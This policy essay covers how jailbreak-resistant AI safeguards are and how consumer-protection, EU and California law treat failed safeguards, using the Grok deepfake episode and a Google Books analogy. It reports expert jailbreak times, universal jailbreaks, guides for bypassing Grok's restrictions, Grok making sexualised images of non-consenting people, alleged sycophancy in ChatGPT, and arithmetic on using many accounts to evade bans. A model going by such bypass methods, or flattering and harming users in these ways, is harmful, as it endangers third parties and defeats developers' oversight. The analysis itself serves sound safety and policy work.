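The rise from ten minutes to seven hours comes from two tests of safeguards against biological misuse. Experts got past the first model's safeguards with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent one for the second. These figures measure the time an expert needs to find the first jailbreak that works. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but the first test shows that a novice who can copy a published one needs hardly any time.

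Biology is among the best-defended subjects. UK AISI found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful requests through, and some models answered a few of them without any jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI explains that this is why a model can look robust in its developer's published tests, but users then quickly post toxic outputs from it. He says his team takes about 30 minutes to jailbreak the latest models from some companies and about five hours for those from others.

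More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, UK AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. It attributes the rest mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. Its experts also needed much less time to break the safeguards on open-weight models than those on the best-defended closed models.

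Even the strongest defences have not held up for long. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Results for the newest models

Claude Fable 5.2 went on general release in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, which organisations must apply to use. Fable's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone.

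Tests of Mythos give some idea of what a user could gain by getting past the safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from the system card, the developer's account of its tests. Thirteen of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished their task in 16 hours without the model. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

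In its September system card for the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". This does not rule out less severe ones, and Anthropic was still drafting a severity scale with its partners when it redeployed Fable 5 in the summer.

The Fable 5 system card describes a safeguard that has an older model, Opus 4.8, answer in place of Fable 5 when a classifier detects a request about hacking. In Anthropic's tests of hacking skill, Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the safeguard works when users ask openly for help, but it doesn't show what happens when someone disguises the request.

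GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the disguised requests for help with computer crime in OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol therefore complied almost five times as often. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's refusals. The company also runs separate classifiers, which may have blocked some of the 8.5 percent that Astra did not refuse.

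If OpenAI took the jailbreaks from attacks that had worked on earlier models, the comparison favours Astra, because nobody designed those attacks to defeat Astra's new training. In its safety overview, OpenAI also cites internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that Astra is more robust than Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version, so a developer would have to repeat the tests to know whether the figure still holds.

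In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI compared four companies' models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak that gets help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models.

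The test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google may have closed some of that gap with Gemini 4. The $14,000 is less than half the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allowed their novice, so a developer that wanted to use FAR.AI's result in a safety case like theirs would need a more expensive test.

Anthropic also changed Fable 5's safeguards soon afterwards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests they block by about 85 percent, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. Anthropic had at first accepted these mistaken blocks because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Fable 5 still blocked sensitive work such as virology. The looser filter may be just as hard to get past on the topics it still covers, but FAR.AI's July result cannot show that because it predates the change.

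### Fixed tests and testers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is cheap to run and gives every system the same test, so it is useful for comparing versions of a filter. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 recorded exchanges this way to choose between designs before paying anyone to attack the final one. But real attackers adapt to the defence and look for whatever the developer overlooked, which a fixed set of attacks cannot do.

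Sharma and colleagues tried to make their fixed set of attacks demanding by including some entirely new ones and some designed to get round classifiers. No single method in the set got answers to all ten questions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Within weeks, someone in the public challenge found a universal jailbreak for a system built with the same technique.

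An attacker who keeps trying can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.956^20). Real attempts are not independent, because some methods fail every time while others work repeatedly, and an attacker soon learns which to keep.

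When testers can adapt their attacks, how much it means that nobody broke a system in a certain number of hours still depends on how skilled the testers were and what they had to gain. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants earned a reward as soon as an answer reached half of the full detail, which gave them little reason to seek a more detailed one.

Testers' access to a system can matter as much as their skill in finding ways around its safeguards. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed and the internal reasoning of its monitoring software. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. With such access, experts can find in hours what an outsider might take weeks to discover. The time they take to find a first bypass is therefore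 a cautious estimate of how long a single outsider would need, but a poor estimate for thousands of outsiders who share what they find and have no deadline.

### Is a higher cost of attack enough?

Anthropic does not claim that its classifiers stop everything. Sharma and colleagues expected people to find weaknesses with further testing, and recommended combining the classifiers with monitoring and rapid repair. They argue that a jailbreak gives a criminal little useful help if it takes a long time to find and the developer soon blocks it.

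Testers of the final 2026 design needed 30 hours to find its one high-risk failure. At their average rate of 114 attempts an hour, that is about 3,400 attempts, many of which the filter would have flagged. This suggests that a developer watching for accounts with many flagged requests would have a good chance of noticing such an attacker before the attack worked.

Anthropic has also shown that it can repair a known weakness. A jailbreak technique prompted US export controls in 2026, and Fable 5 returned by July 1 with a new classifier that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Like any result on a fixed test, this figure applies to an attack that the developer already knew about. Anthropic made the repair only after someone had discovered the problem and reported it or used it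 openly. A criminal who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, so monitoring has to catch the cases that nobody reports.

UK AISI defends imperfect safeguards on different grounds. It expects that other developers will eventually be able to build models with the same dangerous abilities cheaply, and that some of those models will have weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on today's leading models delay criminals' easy access to those abilities. Governments and companies can use this delay, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. On this view, a safeguard that fails after a year of attacks could still have been worth having if they used that year to prepare.

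## What does the law do when a promised safeguard fails?

A filter that criminals get past after a year may have been worth installing, but its developer can still be liable, depending on what the law required and what the developer had said about the filter.

Suppose burglars break into a town library's reference room and take a manual on poisons. If the law requires a result, the library is liable because the manual is gone. If the law requires reasonable effort, a court asks whether the lock was good enough for what the room contained. If the law requires only an honest description of the safeguard, the library is liable if it advertised a steel door and fitted a plywood one, whether or not anyone broke in.

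### Advertised safeguards

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice, even if the company didn't mean to mislead. The company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a developer must test its filter before advertising that it blocks jailbreaks.

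In 2003, the clothing company Guess settled FTC charges over its promise to store customers' details in "an unreadable, encrypted format at all times". An attacker had read credit card numbers in plain text by typing database commands into the company's website, a well-known technique. Because Guess had described a specific safeguard, the FTC only had to compare that description with how the company stored the data.

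Most security promises are vaguer, and the FTC judges them by whether the company's measures were reasonable. In a 2014 statement marking its fiftieth data-security settlement, the agency wrote that it does not require perfect security and that a breach alone does not prove a violation. Reasonableness depends on the amount and sensitivity of the information a company holds, the size and complexity of its business, and the cost of better tools.

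The FTC can also act against poor security as an unfair practice, even if the company promised nothing. Hackers broke into the computers of the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the details of more than 619,000 customers. In 2015, the Third Circuit let the FTC's case go ahead. The judges described a test that compares the harm that weak security is likely to cause with the cost of improving it. They thought that after the second attack Wyndham should have known it might fail this test.

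By the same reasoning, a developer that leaves a published jailbreak working for months is in a worse position than one whose safeguard fails against a new attack. Practicality also matters. Hardly any regulator would insist on a filter like Anthropic's first prototype, which refused almost half of ordinary requests. But the company's 2026 design refuses very few and costs little to run, so other developers will find it harder to argue that a strong filter would ruin their product.

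The FTC has brought a case about a safeguard very similar to an output filter. Evolv sold scanners to schools and said that they used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. In 2024, the agency alleged that Evolv had overstated both abilities, and cited a seven-inch knife that a scanner had reportedly missed and a student had then used in a stabbing. The FTC objected to what Evolv had told the schools, and did not argue that a scanner must catch every knife. Evolv agreed to a settlement that let some schools cancel their contracts.

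This law is hard to apply to dangerous capabilities for two reasons. First, deception law protects people who rely on a claim when they choose a product, but the victims of a chemical attack may never have used the chatbot that helped the attacker. Second, a court order against an AI developer would probably have to name specific measures, and attackers might find a way past those within months. In 2018, the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to make its data security reasonable without saying what it had to do.

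### The inquiries and lawsuits of 2026

The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on October 14, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). A source told Axios that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents and safeguarding practices. The agency also wants marketing materials and details of privacy policies, and it plans to make executives testify.

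With both sets of documents, investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its own staff had found. They can check Anthropic's figure of over 99 percent for the classifier that blocks one jailbreak technique against test results. OpenAI's description of its refusal training as "enormously successful" is harder to check and closer to ordinary sales talk, which deception law mostly tolerates. The demands are only a way to gather evidence, not accusations that either company broke the law.

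On the same day, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks.

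Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI under state consumer protection law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of not adequately disclosing risks it knew about. The complaint is mainly about whether OpenAI described ChatGPT honestly, but the court orders the states want would go much further than correcting its advertising. In addition to penalties and damages, they want orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values.

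OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". The second point is a good answer to the claim that a single harmful conversation proves a violation, and the FTC's data-security policy supports it. But it doesn't answer the accusation that OpenAI knew of particular risks and told parents the product was safe, because a company can run reasonable safeguards and still describe them falsely.

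### Duties fixed in advance

Deception law rarely applies until a company says something about its product. Legislators can instead set duties before anything goes wrong, and so can a judge who approves an agreement like the one between Anthropic and the music publishers.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to, and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

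In the code's copyright chapter, signatories promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms of use. The safety chapter, which covers the most capable models and their most serious risks, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and lists jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples.

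Both passages require effort, but the one in the safety chapter requires more. Under the copyright chapter, a developer could argue that a filter which stops ordinary users from receiving pages of a novel is proportionate, even if Ahmed and colleagues could extract the novel with a jailbreak. That argument fails under the safety chapter, where the safeguard has to work against people trying to defeat it. However, "sufficiently" can't mean completely, because UK AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested and no developer would meet that standard.

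The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The state does not have to find a consumer who relied on the statement, which avoids the difficulty with FTC cases about dangerous capabilities. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

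Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing these risks. The state can therefore enforce a document such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company decides most of what it promises in its framework, and it can change those promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

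This gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer could defend almost any filter as one that "sufficiently" minimises risk, whereas a promise of 1,000 hours of outside attacks before every release would be easy to check and to break. SB 53 requires honest description, but only as much effort as the company has promised. The EU code, by contrast, sets a minimum that the developer did not write alone.

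Congress has passed no equivalent. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Because that liability would depend on what happened, developers might be liable even if they had good safeguards.

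### Grok and the images of January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could tell Grok to undress real people in photographs. Grok created and published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) counts at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse among the material that Grok generated and X spread.

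X first limited the image tool to paying subscribers. On January 14, its safety team announced stronger restrictions, according to DW. "The Grok account" would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. X would also block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

Reuters reporters began testing Grok the same day, and the Irish Examiner published their account as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In their invented scenarios, the person pictured had not consented and, in many cases, was vulnerable. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

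The success rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few prompts. Of the 24 requests that did not produce such an image, only seven got a reply calling the request inappropriate. Others got an error message, no response, or a picture of someone else. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time.

X's statement may have been literally true. It referred to "the Grok account", which posts publicly on X, and Reuters found that this account no longer produced the same flood of images. The reporters got their images from the Grok chatbot. But under deception law, what matters is how a reasonable consumer would understand a claim, and many people who read that X had stopped Grok from undressing real people would have thought this applied to Grok in general. Wayne Unger, a law professor, told Reuters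 that the FTC could act against xAI for unfair or deceptive practices, though he thought the states were more likely to.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a Wired investigation in June found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Guides to bypassing the January restrictions were circulating openly. The images may have been made before the restrictions, so the guides are better evidence that the restrictions were failing.

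### What regulators could ask about Grok

The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the Online Safety Act requires a platform to take "proportionate measures" to keep people from encountering illegal material, such as intimate images shared without consent. This is a duty to make an effort, and a platform that breaches it can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom called the January restrictions a "welcome development". Ofcom nevertheless kept the investigation open.

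Reuters found the failures in the standalone chatbot, but Ofcom could not investigate whether xAI had done enough to stop that chatbot from creating the images. It could investigate only whether X had done enough to stop them from spreading. The Act covers what users share with one another and what search services return. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a picture a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet is generally outside those rules unless it is pornographic, in which case the main requirement is an age check.

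The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, is investigating X and xAI, including whether they had appropriate safeguards against the use of personal data to make harmful images. Since February 6, it has also been a crime in the UK for users to create or request such an image of an adult without their consent.

Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok in February and March, under a plan listed in Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Ofcom found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed the problem, and in October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not published even a provisional finding on the images.

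The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms. An official said X's new measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two of the duties at issue. X had to "diligently assess and mitigate" the risks of adding Grok to its platform and send the Commission a risk report before adding it.

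Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One described the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". These omissions could be the easiest part of the case to prove. The Commission needs only the reports to find that X failed to assess a risk, but finding that X failed to mitigate it means judging how good the restrictions were and how much better they could have been.

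The European Commission requires mitigation to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", a standard it also used against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The word "effective" makes results relevant, but the Commission did not treat every scam advertisement on Facebook as a violation. It objected that Meta had reported much the same risk four times without learning from experience. X would be in a similar position if it had known about the guides to bypassing its restrictions and done nothing. On December 3, more than ten months after the Commission opened the Grok case, Vergnolle wrote that the case was still unresolved.

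California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the "avalanche" of images shocking and began investigating whether they broke state law, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). In November, several people sued, alleging that Grok had made naked images from photographs taken of them as children, according to Hutchinson's *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (2026). Vergnolle cites a complaint against xAI alleging that the company lacked "industry-standard guardrails". If such a case depends on whether xAI took reasonable care, the Reuters comparison will help the plaintiffs, because three competitors had shown that a chatbot could refuse these requests.

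Since December 2, 2026, a new rule in the EU's AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

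The wording of the ban suggests that a general image generator would be illegal if it produced even one such picture. But a provider may sell a system that has adequate technical safeguards against such images, such as abuse detection, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. A company like xAI would therefore again have to defend its efforts rather than its results, and regulators would have to decide how many bypasses make a safeguard inadequate. The reporters' bikini pictures would probably not count as failures, because they showed neither intimate parts nor explicit acts.

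The EU's ban on AI "nudification" should be easiest to apply to sites built for that purpose, because they have no safeguards to defend. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular of these sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

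## Can the Google Books test be applied to safety?

Consumer law and the EU's rules mostly concern what a company promised and how hard it tried. The Google Books judges looked instead at what a user could get out of the system and whether it was worth the trouble. Put generally, their test was whether a persistent user could get a substitute for the protected thing with less effort and expense than the lawful alternative would take.

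In the Google Books case, the user was someone who kept running new searches, the lawful alternative was buying the book, and the protected thing was the author's writing. For a chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent, the protected thing is the ability to make one. Market substitution is replaced by uplift, which is how much a system helps someone do harm beyond what they could do without it. A restriction passes this version of the test if even a persistent user gets too little uplift to be worth the effort. The judges ruled only on copyright, so the safety version is an argument by analogy and has no legal authority.

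Clymer and colleagues suggest a comparison much like the court's. In clear cases, they write, experts could simply judge whether users would spend more time jailbreaking an assistant than its answers would save them. Suppose a question takes three days to answer in a library. A user who needs a week to jailbreak the assistant would do better in the library, but one who needs an hour would save nearly three days.

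A restriction has to impose more work when the knowledge is harder to find elsewhere. The court's comparison was easy because anyone can buy a novel for about $15, so a few hours of searching for scattered snippets is enough to protect the book. A novice who wants a nerve agent may have no alternative at any price, and might therefore spend months on a jailbreak.

### Is a jailbreaker a searcher or a hacker?

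The judges considered searchers and hackers separately, and the standard for hackers was easier for Google to meet. They looked at what weeks of searching had produced, but for hackers Google only had to show that it took effective security measures. The burden then shifted to the plaintiffs to rebut that showing.

A jailbreaker gets her answer through the same interface as every other user, so she is more like the plaintiffs' researchers than like a hacker. The hacker is more like someone who steals the model's weights and can run the model without the filter.

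The comparison is imperfect because the plaintiffs' researchers ran ordinary word searches, whereas a jailbreaker may disguise her request and break the terms of use. Glukhov and colleagues' advice to treat filtering as a computer security problem is closer to how the judges treated hackers. But an output restriction is meant to control what people can get by typing, and people with bad intentions will type deceptive things. If every jailbreak counted as hacking, a developer that had taken reasonable precautions could say its restriction worked no matter what users had obtained.

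### How many failures are tolerable?

The judges accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, as long as the effect on the market was not significant. Suppose 1,000 people try hard to get past a restriction and one succeeds. If the restriction protects a $15 novel, the author loses one sale, but if it blocks instructions for a weapon that kills 1,000 people, that one success could lead to 1,000 deaths.

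A safety claim doesn't have to rule out every failure. A developer that accepted no risk could not release a capable model, and Clymer and colleagues accept some expected harm up to a limit. The court's approach works fairly well for a restriction against writing scam emails, because each failure does limited damage and the total is what matters. It works badly for weapons that could kill thousands, where nearly all the expected harm may come from one successful attempt.

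Courts also demand more certainty about future harm than a safety engineer would. According to the opinion that the Authors Guild reprinted with its petition, the HathiTrust court dismissed the danger of hacking partly by citing a Supreme Court rule that a future injury must be "certainly impending". An attack with a 1 percent chance in a given year would not meet that standard, but a 1 percent chance of thousands of deaths is a good reason to hold back a product. A court can wait to see whether an author loses sales, because it can award her money afterwards.

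### What repeated tries can achieve

Google Books returned the same snippets even if a user ran the same search a thousand times. A chatbot's output is usually partly random, so it may refuse a prompt 999 times and answer it on the next try.

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a user who makes 1,000 tries has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans her account after 20 tries, her chance is about 2 percent.

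The ban loses its effect if she can easily replace the account. Fifty accounts with 20 tries each give her 1,000 tries and a 63 percent chance again. Getting all fifty past the identity checks takes her about 50 days if each account takes a day, but less than an hour if each takes a minute.

The tries can also come from many people. If 5,000 people each make 20 tries before a ban, about 99 of those people will succeed. The developer would need to reduce p to about one in ten million to keep the chance of even one success in those 100,000 tries below 1 percent.

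Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Someone who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, but someone who repeats one random prompt 1,000 times has only a 0.1 percent chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general formula, in which each prompt has its own chance of success:

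1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one prompt gets past a filter can be high even when no single prompt works often, which makes testing difficult. If a filter stops every one of N independent test attempts, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below about 3/N. Showing that p is below one in ten million would take about 30 million attempts, all of them stopped.

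Jones and colleagues tried to forecast rare failures from much smaller tests. They had a version of Claude without refusal training write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they then calculated how likely the tested model was to give one particular harmful answer, so they could measure even tiny probabilities without waiting for a prompt to work.

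The success rate of the best prompt rose in a regular way as the number of prompts grew. If this rate is written as 10^−x, x shrinks by roughly the same fraction with each tenfold increase in prompts. For example, if the best of 100 prompts works one time in a million (x = 6) and the best of 1,000 works one time in 10,000 (x = 4), x has shrunk by a third. The best of 10,000 should then work about one time in 460 (x = 2.67), and the best of 100,000 about one time in 60 (x = 1.78).

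Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to predict that a filter with a clean test record will fail once millions of people use it. But the simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not adapt to the model's answers, so the method may underestimate the risk from determined people.

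A developer could remove the randomness from a model's output so that the same prompt always gets the same answer, just as the same search in Google Books always returned the same snippets. But an attacker could still change a comma and try for a different answer. Google's users could change their searches too, but every search drew on the same limited stock of snippets.

### When is a partial answer useless?

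The judges thought scattered snippets were a poor substitute for a book even if they added up to 16 percent of it. Fragments of dangerous knowledge may be worth more than fragments of a novel, because a chemist can often work out a missing step in a procedure, while a reader cannot work out a novel's missing sentences from the ones around them.

A partial answer is least useful to a novice whose project has many difficult steps. She can't fill the gaps herself and may not notice a wrong answer until the whole project fails. A trained microbiologist who is stuck on one step needs only one good answer. A hacker can run a piece of code and see at once whether it works.

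Chatbot users can also choose their fragments, which Google's fixed strips made difficult. A user can ask for exactly the step she is missing, and she can give the pieces to a second AI model and ask it to fill the gaps.

Copyright and safety also differ in how they treat facts. The student who looked up Roosevelt's polio hardly counted against Google, because she took only a fact, and copyright does not protect facts. But the facts in instructions for a weapon are what make them dangerous, so a safety restriction has to prevent the kind of leak that the judges were most willing to excuse.

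Sometimes a complete copy is harmless because its quality is poor. The judges cited two earlier cases about image search engines, where the courts had noted that the thumbnails were too coarse to replace the original pictures. Similarly, a jailbroken model's answers may be harmless if the jailbreak makes the model much less accurate. But a search engine sets the resolution of its thumbnails, whereas attackers can look for another jailbreak, one that reduces accuracy less.

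### What if an unrestricted model is nearly as good?

Google's snippets did less harm because a searcher who gave up on them could buy the book cheaply, and the author would be paid. An attacker who gives up on jailbreaking a chatbot may be able to download an open-weight model with weak safeguards or none. The attacker may then do just as much harm with that model, even if the chatbot itself adds little.

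How much the chatbot adds depends partly on how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Several groups estimated this lag in 2026:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared overall ability. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a public closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
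- The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in overall ability since January 2026. Its estimate in October 2025 was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so the gap is not steadily closing.
- For hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate Epoch AI index. The leading open-weight model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.
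- UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held.

These figures depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune models to public questions, so public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

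#### The case for counting the alternative

An attacker has little reason to struggle with a well-protected model if an unprotected one can do the task. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, tasks in hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task when UK AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

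*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the other two tests also suggest that safeguards on Chinese open-weight models are weak.

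Open-weight models are also cheap to use. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment with the web browser Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, had published fixes for security flaws but had not yet delivered them to users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and wrote an attack that could steal passwords from anyone who opened a web page. The computing cost $1,000, whereas FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than $14,000 for the best-protected closed models. Someone who wanted the Firefox attack would therefore do better to download GLM-5.3, so a closed model that could also write it would add little to the danger.

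#### The case against

A model that is nearly as good on average may still fail at a crucial step. UK AISI tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. An attacker who jailbroke the stronger model would gain its help with whatever later steps it could complete. UK AISI also warns that its results cover only hacking, so they are weak evidence about whether an open-weight model would be an equally good alternative for someone making a biological weapon.

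The lag can also change quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and a month later it was 93 days behind. By then its score was 337, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. A developer that justified a weak filter by pointing to Kimi would have to repeat the comparison for every new release.

Counting the alternative can also make a dangerous release look acceptable. In the earlier invented example, an unrestricted assistant raised the number of successful attacks from 0.008 to 0.150 a year. That added 142 expected deaths, above the developer's limit of 50. Now suppose that an open-weight model has already raised the number of attacks to 0.120. The unrestricted assistant would add only 30 expected deaths, so the developer could release it without any safeguards, even though total expected deaths would rise to 150. The open-weight developer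 could then justify its next release on the grounds that the assistant is already available.

Copyright law has a rule against this kind of reasoning. The Supreme Court said in 1994 that judges must consider both the copier's own effect on the market and the effect if such conduct became "unrestricted and widespread", as the Authors Guild noted in its petition. The Google Books judges likewise compared the effort of searching with the price of a lawful copy, and did not mention how easily a reader might find a pirated one. If pirated copies counted, Google could have argued that snippets did no harm to any book already pirated online.

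An open-weight model is usually lawful to download, so it is not quite the counterpart of a pirated book. But the 1994 rule suggests a fairer way to account for it. A developer could count only the harm its release adds beyond what the open-weight model already makes possible, but would also have to estimate the harm if every developer relied on equally weak restrictions. In the example, the first estimate is 30 deaths a year. The second is at least 142, because the open-weight model would be part of the conduct under review rather than the baseline.
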